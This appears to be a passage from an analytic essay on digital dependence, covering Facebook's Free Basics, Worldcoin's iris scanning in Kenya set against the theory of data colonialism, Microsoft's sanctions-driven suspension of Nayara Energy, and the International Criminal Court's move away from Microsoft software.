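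Nothias gives two main reasons why African activists didn't fight Free Basics as Indians had. First, Facebook stopped running big publicity campaigns and worked more closely with civil society. Through a South African foundation, it helped 100 organisations, many of them charities, build versions of their sites for Free Basics. Second, activists had more urgent worries. Between 2014 and 2016, governments restricted internet access during about a third of elections in sub-Saharan Africa. The Ugandan entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime had planned to write a post about the dangers of Free Basics, but then her government blocked social media and mobile money on election day.

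The think tank Research ICT Africa also argued in 2016 that zero-rating was worthwhile because it gave people with little money a way onto the internet and could increase competition when smaller operators offered it. Facebook's main African partner, Airtel, was generally not the largest operator in its markets.

Governments and operators could both withdraw the service. Egypt stopped it in December 2015, two months after its launch there, reportedly because Facebook refused to let the government spy on users. The service had more than 3 million users in the country, according to TechRadar's *Facebook's free internet program shuts down in Egypt*. Operators in Madagascar, Malawi and Tanzania also dropped it. Users with money could buy data and replace the lost sites in minutes. But in 2020 a gigabyte cost 5.8 percent of average monthly income across Africa, and 24 percent in the Central African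 Republic. People who couldn't pay that had to wait until prices fell or somebody else offered free access.

### Whether users moved on to the full internet

Facebook described Free Basics as a bridge to the full internet. Facebook's *One Year In* (2015) stated that more than half of the people who came online through Internet.org were paying for data within 30 days. None of the operators that BuzzFeed News asked could confirm the figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show how many of those people would have bought data anyway. Estimating that would require a comparison with similar people who weren't offered the service.

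The best independent evidence is a survey of 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, including India, by the Alliance for Affordable Internet, a group led by the Web Foundation. The Web Foundation's *The data packages users really want* (2016) reports that only 12 percent of those who had used zero-rated services were new to the internet. ICTworks reports higher shares in India (15 percent) and Peru (22 percent). Most of those already online seem to have used free sites to stretch the data they bought.

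The survey probably understates the benefit to the poorest, whom it didn't specifically target. It also covered every kind of zero-rating, and only about a tenth of respondents had tried any, so the 12 percent amounts to roughly a hundred people. But Facebook's own figures for Egypt similarly imply that about two-thirds of users there had been online before.

That still leaves about a million Egyptians whom Facebook counted as previously unconnected. Maria Ressa, who ran the Philippine news site Rappler and later became a prominent critic of Facebook, said in a promotional video at the launch that the service let the site reach people who wouldn't normally have access to it. Some people clearly got information they would otherwise have lacked.

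It is unclear whether free access required Facebook to select the sites. In one survey, 82 percent of respondents said they would prefer free data that was limited by time or volume but worked on any site. Facebook argued that no operator could afford to give away the whole internet, but a capped allowance doesn't require that. Global Voices called the restrictions "largely artificial". Facebook's engineers give a partly technical explanation, that running other sites' scripts through a shared proxy would have exposed users to attacks. By 2020 they had found a way to run them safely.

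### Charges for free data

In *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet. People Got Charged Anyway* (The Wall Street Journal, January 2022), Scheck, McGinty and Purnell reported on internal Facebook documents about free-data products in countries including Pakistan, Indonesia and the Philippines. Software faults at Facebook had caused operators to charge people using the apps in free mode, and many found out only when their prepaid credit ran out. Facebook had known about the problem for months without fixing it, and an employee wrote in a memo that the charges breached the company's transparency principle.

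Facebook estimated in a company document that the charges grew from about $1.3 million a month to $7.8 million a month in the year to July 2021. Nothias told NYU that this came to nearly $100 million in a single year. That is probably too high, because it multiplies the $7.8 million by twelve, and the charges seem to have been lower earlier in the year. Facebook also adjusted its estimate for purchasing power, so the sums would have been smaller at ordinary exchange rates. The money went to the operators, and Facebook doesn't appear to have profited directly. But people whose whole phone plan cost a few dollars a month could also lose the ability to make calls when they lost their balance.

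### What remains of the service

In 2020 Facebook began testing Discover, a successor to Free Basics, in Peru. It lets people open any website free, but without video and most images. This addresses the complaint that Facebook picks the sites, but Discover doesn't treat all sites equally. In the Philippines, Lucy Pei, Benedict Olgado and Roderic Crooks found that most sites in Discover appeared as rows of grey boxes with messages to pay for data to see the photos, while Facebook kept its features intact. Yahoo was unusable without paid data because visitors had to see an image to prove they were human.

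Meta was still expanding this model in 2024. That July, the Nepalese operator Ncell launched Discover and a free, reduced version of Facebook. *Ncell launches Facebook basic mode and Discover* (Dinesh, 2025) described both as available in October 2025.

Free Basics continues to operate on a smaller scale. AppGoblin's *Free Basics by Facebook* reports that Meta updated the Android app on 8 December 2025 and estimates that the app has 288,000 monthly users. That figure doesn't count people who use the mobile website. A Facebook page for developers still invites them to apply to have their websites included.

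## Iris scans in Kenya and the theory of data colonialism

Facebook learned which sites people visited because their requests passed through its servers. In Kenya, a project called Worldcoin made the exchange explicit by giving people cryptocurrency for scans of their irises. Couldry and Mejias developed the theory of data colonialism to explain what companies take in exchanges like these and why people come to accept them. They first published it in 2018, three years before Worldcoin started collecting data in Kenya, so they didn't design it to fit this case.

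### How daily life becomes data

Couldry and Mejias argue that data exists only once somebody has arranged to record part of life. A walk to work leaves no data unless a phone logs it, and somebody had to decide that the phone would log the route. Businesspeople often call data the new oil, as if it were a natural substance waiting to be found. That comparison hides the decision to record and makes data collection look inevitable. In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias cite the legal scholar Julie Cohen, who compares this attitude to *terra nullius*, the colonial doctrine that inhabited land belonged to nobody and was there for the taking.

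They call the arrangements that make people's lives recordable "data relations", by analogy with labour relations. Selling one's time for a wage became normal under industrial capitalism, and they expect supplying data to become just as normal. A courier who must keep a tracking app open to receive orders is already in both kinds of relation, because the company gets the deliveries and a detailed record of the courier's movements and stops.

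Couldry and Mejias call the industry that profits from this the "social quantification sector". It includes device makers such as Apple and Samsung, platforms such as Google and Tencent, and data brokers such as Acxiom, which combine and sell records about people. They also count firms such as Uber and Netflix, which couldn't operate without such data. They point as well to the many ordinary companies outside the sector that now run their logistics on data collected internally.

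### Why they call it colonialism

Jim Thatcher and colleagues introduced the term "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias mean it literally, because they define colonialism by its long-term function. Colonial powers dispossessed people of resources and made this seem normal, which helped to fuel industrial capitalism. Couldry and Mejias draw on the historian Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and forced labour were at the core of capitalism's history. If data is a new resource of the same kind, taking it should prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism. They call that stage "still undefined", which makes the boldest part of their theory hard to test.

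The best-known rival account is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which argues that companies such as Google treat people's experience as free raw material for predicting and influencing their behaviour. Couldry and Mejias read Zuboff as describing a recent, correctable deviation in American capitalism. They think the practice extends far beyond a few rogue companies, into logistics and workplaces, and has roots going back five centuries. If Zuboff is right, reforming certain companies might be enough, but Couldry and Mejias want changes across the whole of society.

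Couldry and Mejias see two centres of power, China and the West, while Kwet concentrates on American ownership. They argue that companies can appropriate people's lives anywhere, including in rich countries.

### How an iris becomes an identity

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded Worldcoin, now called World, with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. The company behind it, Tools for Humanity, has one arm in San Francisco and another in Berlin. Mureithi (2024) reports in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities* that the project's stated aim is a reliable way to tell humans from AI online while preserving privacy. The company says this would enable global democratic processes and eventually support a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

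Such a payment would need a way to stop one person from collecting it twice. World uses the Orb, a device that photographs a person's irises and converts the pattern into a string of numbers called an iris code. A server compares the new code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of part of the project's white paper. If none matches, the applicant receives a World ID. The number of comparisons grows with membership, so the millionth applicant requires almost a million.

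The company told Kenya's regulator that it used zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A website could use one to confirm that a visitor had a valid World ID without learning whose it was.

Tools for Humanity says that the Orb deletes all its data after each scan and that an encrypted copy goes to the user's device. The Block's *Worldcoin seeks to empower users and eliminates option allowing for storage* describes a since-withdrawn option that let Worldcoin store people's biometric data. In May 2024 the Worldcoin Foundation announced that it had also deleted its old collection of iris codes after moving to secure multi-party computation. This technique lets several organisations each hold a fragment of a code and compare codes together without any of them seeing a whole one.

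A simple way to hide the number 7, for example, is to hand out 52, 81 and 74. Each fragment looks random on its own, but together they add up to 207, and the last two digits give the hidden number. The trade publication Biometric Update reports that about a year later the engineering firm Nethermind was running an improved version with universities in Germany, South Korea and California. Neither Tools for Humanity nor the foundation took part in the computation.

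This protects people much better than a single company's database. But *Worldcoin*, a critical article in Citation Needed, objects that a code unique to one person is sensitive even if nobody keeps the photograph. It notes that Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has asked whether the codes might reveal a person's sex, ethnicity or medical conditions. The new system also came too late for the Kenyans who enrolled between 2021 and 2023.

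### Enrolment and suspension in Kenya

Worldcoin had been collecting data in Kenya since 2021, but the country's privacy regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, didn't find out until March 2022, when, Mureithi reports, BuzzFeed approached it for a story. The fullest account of what followed is the High Court of Kenya's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), which includes both the regulator's chronology and the company's defence.

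On 23 June 2022 the regulator told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data for 60 days or until it provided a clear legal basis. The company stopped Orb sign-ups but kept its app running. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The judge later called this "utter defiance", but the lawyers wrote 83 days after the regulator's instruction, and the regulator's registration certificate for the German arm is dated 15 September.

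The company's conduct in 2023 is harder to defend. On 30 May the regulator ordered both arms to stop collecting sensitive data immediately, but the project still held its public launch in July.

New users received 25 free tokens, worth about 7,000 Kenyan shillings or roughly $50. The project also paid Orb operators for each person they enrolled. The newspaper Mwananchi reports that Blania told members of parliament about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by 2 August. Mariblock, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that more than 350,000 people joined within a week of the launch and made up as much as a quarter of all registrations worldwide. The one-week figure is doubtful because Blania's total may include people who enrolled during the two years of testing.

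The government suspended Worldcoin on 2 August 2023. Users lost little, since the World ID was new and Kenya already had national identity cards. In September the regulator cancelled the registrations of both of the company's arms. JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023) describes a decision holding them responsible for breaking the Data Protection Act. A parliamentary committee also found that the company had broken Kenyan law, and said it appeared to have exploited a weak legal framework.

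Immaculate Kassait, the data commissioner, told the committee that her office could investigate but not make arrests. Sharp Daily, a Kenyan news site, reported in June 2024 that Kenya had dropped its investigation. By then the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and four other organisations had taken the matter to court.

### Whether payment amounted to consent

The company told the High Court that participation was voluntary and informed, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary currency for personal data. It also said it had submitted an assessment of the privacy risks in June 2022. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled against it on 5 May 2025.

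Kenyan law requires consent to be free, specific and informed, and companies must ask separately for each use of the data. According to the regulator, the consent form asked people to agree to several uses at once, including creating the ID, training AI models on iris images and training staff. The same agreement covered sending data to countries including Germany, the United States, India and Japan. People could not sign up for the ID without also agreeing to help train AI. Government investigators found that some staff had installed the app for people and accepted the terms on their behalf.

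The judge also held that the company had broken the rules on sending data abroad. CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that the data was stored on Amazon's servers in South Africa. Worldcoin itself therefore depended on another company's cloud.

Aburili reasoned that vulnerable people might find the tokens "an irresistible incentive" and concluded that they had not consented freely. This reasoning is the weakest part of the ruling. Medical researchers pay volunteers, and payment doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. A rule that treated any offer attractive to poor people as suspect would also deny them bargains that richer people are free to make.

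But the case against the company didn't depend on this reasoning. The form combined too many purposes, no matter how much people were paid, and people hadn't consented at all if someone else accepted the terms for them. Payment made the lack of information more serious, because people can weigh $50 against a risk only if they know about the risk.

Aburili ordered the company to erase the biometric data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. She did not ban iris scanning, and the company could return if it carried out an adequate risk assessment, registered the other firms involved and stopped using its cryptocurrency as an inducement. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the order.

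The deletion order doesn't mention AI models. The company had described the first phase of its project as the "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", and its form asked permission to train models on iris images. If it used Kenyan images to train models, it could delete every image and still keep the improved models.

Couldry and Mejias's account of appropriation fits these events well. The company turned a part of people's bodies into new data to build a network from which it hoped to profit. It had yet to earn much from this. In September 2022 its lawyers told the regulator that the German arm had no revenue, so at that stage the company was gaining membership numbers and training material from users rather than revenue.

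The idea of data relations fits less well, because it describes recording as a part of daily life and people visit an Orb only once. World would come closer to the theory if people had to show a World ID every time they logged in somewhere. Even then, zero-knowledge proofs would limit what companies learned, whereas Couldry and Mejias argue that companies collect personal data in order to combine it without limit.

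They also doubt that laws based on individual consent can protect people, because companies can combine separate pieces of data to draw conclusions nobody agreed to. In Kenya, an order under a law of this kind did force a company to delete what it had taken, but the order came four years after collection began.

### Who would control a worldwide register

World has continued to expand. The foundation behind the project raised $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes the launch of anti-fraud tools for banks, including a way to verify AI agents.

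If banks required a World ID, it would matter much more who ran the system. The foundation is a non-profit company in the Cayman Islands and owns a company in the British Virgin Islands that distributes the tokens. Biometric Update counted four people governing the foundation after the project changed its name. According to a copy of the white paper published by WorldDAO, the foundation wants to run the network as a public utility and involve more people in its governance.

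Kenyan users had no comparable say when the project arrived. The organisations that sued said the project's privacy policy required arbitration of disputes outside Kenya. Only a person whose data was involved could file a formal complaint with the regulator, and the organisations could sue only because the court accepted that they were acting in the public interest.

A system for proving uniqueness also works best with a single register. If two companies kept separate registers and never compared their codes, each could enrol the same person, who would then have two identities. Competition usually makes it easier to leave an owner, but here it would weaken the product. People cannot change their irises as they would a password. If the system wrongly rejected someone as a duplicate, that person would depend on the owner to correct the mistake or on banks to accept another document.

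Splitting the codes among universities protects their secrecy, but it doesn't determine who writes the rules or hears appeals. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, has published a proposal for several parties to govern the Orb networks under national or intergovernmental oversight.

The obvious alternative is a state-run identity system. Kenya's Maisha Namba had issued 1.7 million cards by July 2026, according to *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* (Diarra, 2026). A court halted it during 2023 and 2024, and objections over data protection continue. The High Court had also ruled in 2021 that the state illegally skipped a privacy assessment for an earlier scheme, the Huduma card, as the organisations suing Worldcoin reminded the judge. Kenyans can at least vote out the government that runs their identity cards, but public ownership did not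 stop it from breaking privacy law with the Huduma card.

### Whether "colonialism" is the right word

Stefano Calzati argues that Couldry and Mejias treat colonialism as a timeless essence. A theory that covers both the conquest of Peru and an iris scan at an Orb may lose much of what a historian would want to know about either. Calzati also sees such generalising as itself colonising, because it reduces many different struggles to one.

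In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias reply that a general theory can describe a worldwide force without assuming its effects are the same everywhere. Companies and governments promote data collection almost everywhere, and critics who avoid general claims may miss the pattern. They also describe how data colonialism differs from historical colonialism, for example by relying less on physical violence.

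This is a good answer to the complaint about local variety but a weaker one to the complaint about essence. Couldry and Mejias say that colonialism's methods always varied, while its core was a consistent vision in which a few people have a universal claim to the world's resources. If a shared outlook is enough to make something colonial, even when the methods are entirely different, then Calzati's description of the theory seems fair.

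Other critics object that the theory leaves out conquest and violence. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that data collection methods are not colonial because they involve no brutal physical force. They prefer the term "data extractivism". The contrast is especially stark in Kenya, where nobody was forced to visit an Orb, but British settlers had taken much of the best farmland and the colonial government had held tens of thousands of people in detention camps in the 1950s.

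Couldry and Mejias answer that colonial rulers also came to rely on other methods, such as law and the scientific collection of data, and that dispossession can continue through them. But these methods generally followed conquest and were backed by soldiers. Couldry and Mejias therefore explain how colonial rule could become less violent once established, but they don't identify an equivalent of the conquest in data colonialism.

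In *Data Grab* (2024), Mejias and Couldry describe colonialism as a combination of exploring, expanding, exploiting and exterminating. Worldcoin explored and expanded, and the committee's findings suggest that it exploited weak laws, but nothing in the Kenyan case resembles extermination.

The comparison with land is also limited because a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it, while people scanned by an Orb kept their irises and lost control of a copy. A Kenyan court could then order a foreign company to destroy that copy, which is hard to imagine in a colony whose courts answered to the coloniser.

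"Extractivism" is therefore a more accurate term than "colonialism" for what Worldcoin did. The colonial comparison is more useful for asking why so many of the early users were in Kenya. Amnesty International Kenya (2025) called the collection predatory and said it targeted vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion. Mureithi sees the case as part of a pattern in which Western companies use African countries with weak regulation as testing grounds. But authorities in Spain, France and Britain also examined Worldcoin, so weak regulation in former colonies can't be the whole explanation.

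The anthropologist Payal Arora objects on different grounds in *From Pessimism to Promise* (2024), arguing that many young people in the Global South are optimistic about digital technology because it offers them opportunities and pleasures they would otherwise lack. On this view, pessimism about technology is a privilege of people in the West who already have other options. The sociologist Antonio Casilli had earlier warned that careless talk of digital colonialism presents formerly colonised countries as mere victims.

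Evidence from Kenya gives this objection some support. Mureithi notes that cryptocurrencies are popular there and that the country is a world leader in trading them directly between individuals. Some people who visited an Orb may have understood the tokens well and thought they were a good bargain. Aburili's description of the company as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans" hardly fits these people.

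Couldry and Mejias agree that local people shape how data collection develops, and they want marginalised groups to lead the response to it. *Data Grab* describes resistance within, against and beyond the existing system. But Couldry and Mejias still see people's agency mainly in acts of resistance, whereas Arora also has in mind people who use a technology because they like it.

Even a person delighted with 25 tokens had not consented if an operator accepted the terms for them. Kenyan organisations brought the case against Worldcoin, so the criticism did not come only from pessimistic Westerners. After the deletion, the Katiba Institute's director, Nora Mbagathi, said that people in Africa are treated as "an extractable data source".

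## Microsoft's suspension of service to Nayara Energy

In July 2025, the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy went to court in Delhi to regain access to its own data from Microsoft. Microsoft had suspended service after the European Union, where neither company has its headquarters, imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara had paid for its software, and it argued that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension.

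### From the sanctions to the courtroom

Nayara runs India's third-biggest refinery and about 6,600 filling stations. S&P Global puts Nayara's share of the country's refining capacity at about 8 percent. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, and a consortium led by an Italian and a Russian investor holds a similar stake, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

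On 18 July the EU put Nayara on its sanctions list as part of its 18th package against Russia over the war in Ukraine. According to the law professor Theodore Christakis (2025) in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, the EU did so because of Rosneft's stake in the company and the revenue Russia earned through its exports of refined products. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email, Teams messaging and the rest of its office software.

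The exact date of the suspension is uncertain. On 30 July, The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025) placed it "earlier this week", but other accounts are consistent with an earlier start. Nayara therefore went without the service for at least two days but less than two weeks.

Nayara said the suspension came without notice. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company complained that it had lost access to "its own data, proprietary tools, and products" despite holding paid-up licences. It turned to the Indian firm Rediff so that employees could email each other. New mailboxes can be set up quickly, but they don't contain old correspondence, and Rediff could not supply files stored only on Microsoft's servers.

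The refinery also cut production that month. Hydrocarbon Processing attributes the cut to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so it would be wrong to blame Microsoft.

Nayara's contract was with Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, which an Indian court could summon. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara argued the suspension broke the contract and asked for urgent temporary relief under India's arbitration law. Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft had restored the service by the hearing on 30 July, and the judge let Nayara withdraw its petition and return if the problem recurred.

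WorldECR (2025) reports that Nayara announced the court had disposed of its petition "in favour of Nayara Energy". The judge, however, never ruled on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend the service, so the next Indian company in this position has no precedent to rely on. Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU about "service continuity". The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped restore the service, but the talks may have mattered as much.

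### How a sanction becomes a suspension

The EU's sanctions freeze a listed company's assets and forbid anyone under EU jurisdiction to make money or "economic resources" available to it. According to Christakis, the European Commission's guidance is that "labour and services can be considered as economic resources". Providing a listed company with email accounts might therefore be prohibited.

The prohibition has limits, but it covers the European subsidiaries of foreign companies. An engineer in Dublin who repairs a fault affecting a mailbox in Mumbai may break EU law if the mailbox belongs to a company on the sanctions list. Microsoft would need to work out which of its staff and machines in Europe help serve Nayara, and every day of service in the meantime could be a violation.

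Suspending the customer everywhere removes that risk immediately. This leaves Microsoft in a dispute with one customer, which a company of its size can easily withstand. Microsoft can then look for an exemption or a way to provide the service without European involvement.

This is Christakis's reconstruction, not Microsoft's explanation. It fits the public record, in which Christakis found no EU order to cut Nayara off, no order to restore the service and no published licence allowing it. If the reconstruction is right, Microsoft made the decision itself, under a general rule that did not mention Nayara's email. Nayara could contest its place on the sanctions list, but there was no official decision about its software to appeal.

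India's government responded that it "does not recognise unilateral sanctions". Although this position kept the EU's rules out of Indian law, Microsoft still suspended an Indian company's email in India. A country that relies on an American supplier is therefore exposed to the American government and to any other government with power over part of the supplier's business.

### Adobe in Venezuela and Amsterdam Trade Bank

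Christakis describes a similar sequence in Venezuela, this time under American sanctions. In October 2019 Adobe, which makes Photoshop and widely used PDF software, announced that it would shut off its online services to everyone in the country, including people with no connection to its government, to comply with a US executive order. Within weeks, after discussions with the US government, Adobe obtained a licence and restored the services.

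Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank, failed before a licence could help it. Its Russian parent, Alfa Bank, came under American and British sanctions in 2022. The EU had not directly sanctioned the Dutch bank, but Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it. It went bankrupt that April, although it owned more than it owed.

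The case can't show that losing its technology alone would have made the bank fail, because it lost its accounts at the same time. But a bank has less time to recover than a refiner, which can buy and sell oil by telephone for a few days. A bank that can't make payments may lose its customers before its lawyers find an exemption.

### The prosecutor's email

The best-known and most disputed case involves Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, whom the United States sanctioned under an executive order President Donald Trump signed in February 2025. That May the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. The passage is preserved on the mailing list Nexa (2025).

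Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both statements could be true if Microsoft kept serving the court while one official lost an account. It is unclear who closed that account.

Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told British MPs on 10 February 2026 that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). The company later asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Milward's answer is the clearest public statement of Microsoft's side, and since the company wanted it changed, it would be unsafe to rely on either version of who closed the account.

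### How far the court has moved

In October 2025 the International Criminal Court was about to sign contracts for openDesk, a package of office programs from the German company ZenDiS. The German state owns ZenDiS and founded it to make the country's public bodies less dependent on foreign software, according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office 'to remain autonomous'* (2025). The plan covered about 1,800 workstations, according to Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025).

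The court also uses open-source software beyond office programs. In May 2026 it sought technical support for two versions of Linux and a database program in a notice, ICC's *EOI 134930 SUSE, Ubuntu and Postgres Support Licences* (2026). By late September it was using openDesk instead of Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The replacement took about eleven months, although it isn't clear whether every workstation has moved or what other American technology remains. Like Kerala's schools, the court could switch while its old software still worked.

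The court had also paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance. On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court as an institution, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of "crippling its ability to operate". Quell (2026) reported in *'Piece by piece'* that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies and gave American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it.

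The position on software is less severe. On the same day, the US Treasury's sanctions office issued a separate licence for telecommunications and enterprise software, listed in OFAC's *International Criminal Court Designation and General Licenses* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik, relaying the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), reports that American companies may keep supplying and maintaining the court's software, and that the licence has no end date. The licence for activities that maintain the court's general operations lasts 180 days, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026), and expires in early April 2027. The US government could still withdraw the software licence.

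European suppliers have proved unreliable too. In September, before the United States had sanctioned the court itself, the Dutch cloud and secure email provider ProcoliX gave up its contracts with the court because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). An open-source licence would let the court keep using openDesk even if ZenDiS withdrew, but the court would still need someone willing to run the servers.

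The EU has a "blocking statute" that could forbid European companies from complying with the American measures. The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". It would give companies a legal reason to stay, but any that also did business in the United States would have to break either EU or American law.

The court and its members have few ways to influence the decision in Washington. A body representing the court's member states has called for the sanctions to be revoked immediately (ICC, *The Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties regrets sanctions*). Three of the court's judges are suing the US government over the sanctions on them personally (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

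### Which governments can cause a cut-off

European politicians had spent months worrying that Washington might switch off their cloud services when the EU's own sanctions led to Nayara's suspension. Christakis concludes that "many hands can pull a plug", and lists the EU, Britain, the United States and India among the jurisdictions with legal tools that could interrupt a service. These tools include sanctions and export controls, and export controls later affected two AI models.

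The cases support this, but they also show that these governments have unequal power. Christakis notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than 72 percent of Europe's cloud market. A company can respond to European sanctions by withdrawing its European staff and machines from a service, whereas American sanctions apply to the parent company. Even European companies have given in to American pressure. In 2018 SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, suspended some Iranian banks while the EU publicly expressed regret.

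India's part in the Nayara case was also defensive. Nayara could seek to have its service restored through the Indian courts, and India is a market Microsoft would be reluctant to leave. Venezuela's service returned only after the United States issued a licence. Kwet's account of a single American empire leaves out the EU's sanctions on Nayara, but the phrase "many hands" suggests that power is more evenly spread than it is.

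Christakis also argues that such cut-offs are very rare and have been "narrow and targeted". They do seem rare, since the article lists fewer than ten over about a decade. The true number is probably higher, because a small business that lost its email might not hire senior lawyers or attract national newspapers, as Nayara could.

"Narrow" is harder to defend because Adobe's decision covered a whole country. A cut-off aimed at one company can also affect many people outside it when that company runs thousands of filling stations. The American action against the court, a year after Christakis wrote, is mixed evidence. It extended the sanctions from individuals to an entire institution, but the software licence suggests that the US government was reluctant to stop the court's computers overnight.

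### What separate systems would cost

Because foreign suppliers are exposed to so many governments, each country might build its own technology and isolate it from the rest of the world. Christakis calls this inefficient and "technologically brittle" in most contexts. Each country would pay to repeat work others had already done and lose the benefits of scale. It would still depend on foreigners for updates, parts and the digital certificates that computers use to recognise each other, and its isolated system might receive security fixes later than a global one.

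The available figures support part of this. Switzerland is spending $11 million just to trial open-source replacements for Microsoft 365, according to *Switzerland is paying $11 million to stop using Outlook and Teams* (TechSpot, 2026). The Dutch government is testing its own Linux-based system but doesn't expect a first release until the end of 2027 (Haslam, 2026, *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft*), which is longer than a state that lost its software tomorrow could wait.

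But countries can work together. The court took a package that Germany had already paid for, which avoided most of the duplication Christakis warns about. Several governments can share the cost of writing open-source software and still run separate copies. Christakis's objection is strong against full isolation, but much weaker when governments share software this way.

A failure in a shared system can also disrupt many users at once. On Thursday 12 November 2026, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around the world. Microsoft said no security breach was involved, according to Gore-Langton's *Global Microsoft outage leaves Dutch users without email* (2026). Business AM's *Microsoft herstelt wereldwijde storing na meer dan 24 uur* (2026) reports that the failure lasted more than 24 hours, affected 430 million cloud customers and caused disruption in 70 countries, but did not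 affect organisations running the software on local servers.

A single failure doesn't prove that separate systems would be more reliable. Suppose ten countries share a system that fails for one day a year, and that ten separate systems with fewer engineers would each fail for three. Separate systems would triple the total downtime, from ten country-days a year to thirty. But the shared system would fail in all ten countries on the same day, when none of them could help another. Christakis's argument is about average cost and quality, and a government may reasonably pay more to avoid a simultaneous failure.

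### What sovereign clouds promise

American companies have offered a compromise, often called "sovereign cloud", a term they and others now also apply to AI systems sold to states. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep its European services running through political and trade disputes. It also said that staff living in the EU would oversee support engineers' access to customers' systems. Google offered a version of its cloud run by European partners, such as a Thales company in France. Amazon described a European cloud with its own staff and infrastructure, designed to keep working if it lost its connection to the rest of the world.

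These measures protect against different things. Some offers let customers hold their own encryption keys, which stops the provider from reading their files. The provider can still close the account, however, and the key is useless without access to the files. European staff and data centres make it harder for people elsewhere to interfere unnoticed, but an operator that is a subsidiary still has an American owner subject to American law.

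Microsoft and Google also offer software that runs on a customer's own disconnected machines. This provides more protection because the software can keep running after a dispute begins, like the programs in Kerala's schools. Unlike those schools, however, the customer has no right to change or republish the software, and would still need the American company for security updates. With a European partner, a local company controls daily operation, but it needs those updates too.

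None of this was designed for Nayara, which was in India and whose problem was European law. A cloud run entirely from within the EU would have brought it further under the sanctions. The same techniques could help if Microsoft used them to separate its Indian operations, so that it served Indian customers without European employees or servers. The EU's prohibition would then apply to much less of that service, though an American order to the parent company would still cover it.

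Christakis therefore wants governments to agree on when sanctions should apply to digital services. Under such an agreement, authorities would consult each other quickly, protect essential and humanitarian services, and give affected users due process. Christakis concedes that the political climate is poor for this, and talks between the EU and the United States on the related problem of electronic evidence had stalled by the time the article appeared. The software licence for the court shows that a government can exempt a service on the day it imposes sanctions. If the EU had exempted Nayara's email in the same way, Microsoft would have had no reason to suspend it.

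## Starlink and the decisions of a single owner

Microsoft suspended Nayara's email after the EU imposed sanctions. An owner can also cut users off on its own judgment, without a sanction or court order. The clearest example is Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army has relied on it since 2022. Starlink is also spreading across Africa, though not yet to South Africa, where the law requires every telecoms operator to be partly locally owned.

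### How SpaceX can switch off one area or one user

A Starlink customer's terminal, an antenna about the size of a pizza box, exchanges radio signals with satellites passing overhead. The satellites relay the traffic to one another and to stations on the ground. They orbit much lower than older communications satellites, which makes the connection faster, but each one covers a smaller area and soon passes out of range, so SpaceX needs thousands of them. In July 2025 it had more than 7,900, about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Reuters (2025).

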